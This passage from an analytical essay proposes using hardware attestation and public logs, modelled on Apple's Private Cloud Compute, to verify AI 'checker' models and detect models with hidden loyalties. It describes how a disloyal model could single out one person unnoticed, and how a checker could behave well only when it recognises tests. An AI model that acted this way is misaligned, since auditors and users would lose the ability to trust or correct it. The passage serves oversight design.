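Hardware attestation is meant for this situation. A chip in the server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a private key that is built into the hardware. A user's device can then check what the server is running. Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, which it announced in June 2024. Simplified, it works like this:

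1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and enters its hash in an append-only log.
2. A server's hardware signs the hash of the software it is running.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and whether the hash is in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it.

Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promises and considers these enforceable guarantees the most impressive part of the design. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, even its own staff have no special access that would let them bypass the privacy protections during an outage, and an attacker should not be able to single out a particular user. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that later in 2024 Apple released a detailed security guide and a virtual laboratory for inspecting the system. Users still have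 to trust Apple's hardware and the software on their phones, since Apple makes both ends of the connection.

Apple built this system to protect privacy, but the supplier of an AI checker could use the same method. The logged hash would have to cover the standing instructions as well as the weights and the scaffold, because researchers in the e-book experiment made ordinary models act as salespeople just by changing the instructions. The table shows what such a log could reveal.

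| What the supplier does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Gives one user a version that is not in the log | The user's device refuses to connect |
| Logs a special version and gives it to one user | Outsiders can see the extra entry and ask about it |
| Gives every user the same disloyal version | The log shows one ordinary entry |
| Gives every user the same version, which treats one person differently | The log shows one ordinary entry |

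In the first two cases, the log would force a supplier who wanted to deceive a single journalist to either leave public evidence or deceive everyone. In the last case, the model might recognise the journalist from a name in the conversation, and comparing hashes would show nothing wrong.

### Who could recognise a bad entry

A bookshop can spot a false certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered. Similarly, a checker's supplier knows which versions it released, so it can spot and report a false one if an intruder steals its signing key and logs another version. This offers no protection when the supplier itself is disloyal.

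Outsiders cannot recognise a disloyal model on sight, but some have part of the information needed to detect one. Suppose a hotel's bookings through an AI agent halve in the week after an update. The owner knows that the hotel's prices and reviews have not changed, and the public log shows when the model was updated. The agent may have become better at finding good hotels, and the owner has an interest in complaining, but an auditor could test the agent by swapping the hotels' names and checking whether its choices change.

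For the checker, an independent laboratory could do part of the domain owner's job. It would plant loyalties in a set of agents, keep the set secret, and test whether each newly logged version of the checker still catches them. Because it planted the loyalties, the laboratory would know which agents the checker should flag. The tests would not show whether the checker catches kinds of loyalty the laboratory had not thought to plant, and a checker that recognised the tests could behave well only during them.

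### Who could withdraw a checker

Browser makers can remove a CA because most people reach websites through browsers, and because the CA's customers can get an equivalent certificate elsewhere. No one is in the same position with AI checkers. The makers of phones and operating systems come closest, but Apple, Google and Microsoft also offer AI assistants. Each would decide which checkers may be used to check its own products, a more direct conflict of interest than the one Google has over CAs.

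Governments could keep lists of checkers for their own purchases, and smaller buyers could copy those lists, as many programs copy Mozilla's list of CAs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary security frameworks from the US standards agency, NIST, and a centre where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats. These could spread a warning quickly, but neither could make a rejected product stop working, as a browser maker can.

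The evidence would also be easier to dispute. Wayne's signatures left no doubt about eMudhra's keys, whereas a claim that a checker overlooks one hotel chain would rest on statistics from thousands of conversations, and the supplier could argue about every choice the testers made.

Whoever keeps the list could avoid much of this argument by placing the burden of proof on the supplier, as Google did with eMudhra's second root. To stay on the list, a supplier would have to log every version, open its training records to an auditor and submit each release for testing. The keeper could then remove a checker for failing to meet these conditions, without proving that it was disloyal. The dates in the log would also allow a partial withdrawal, in which buyers reject versions released after a certain day and keep using older ones while they look for a replacement.
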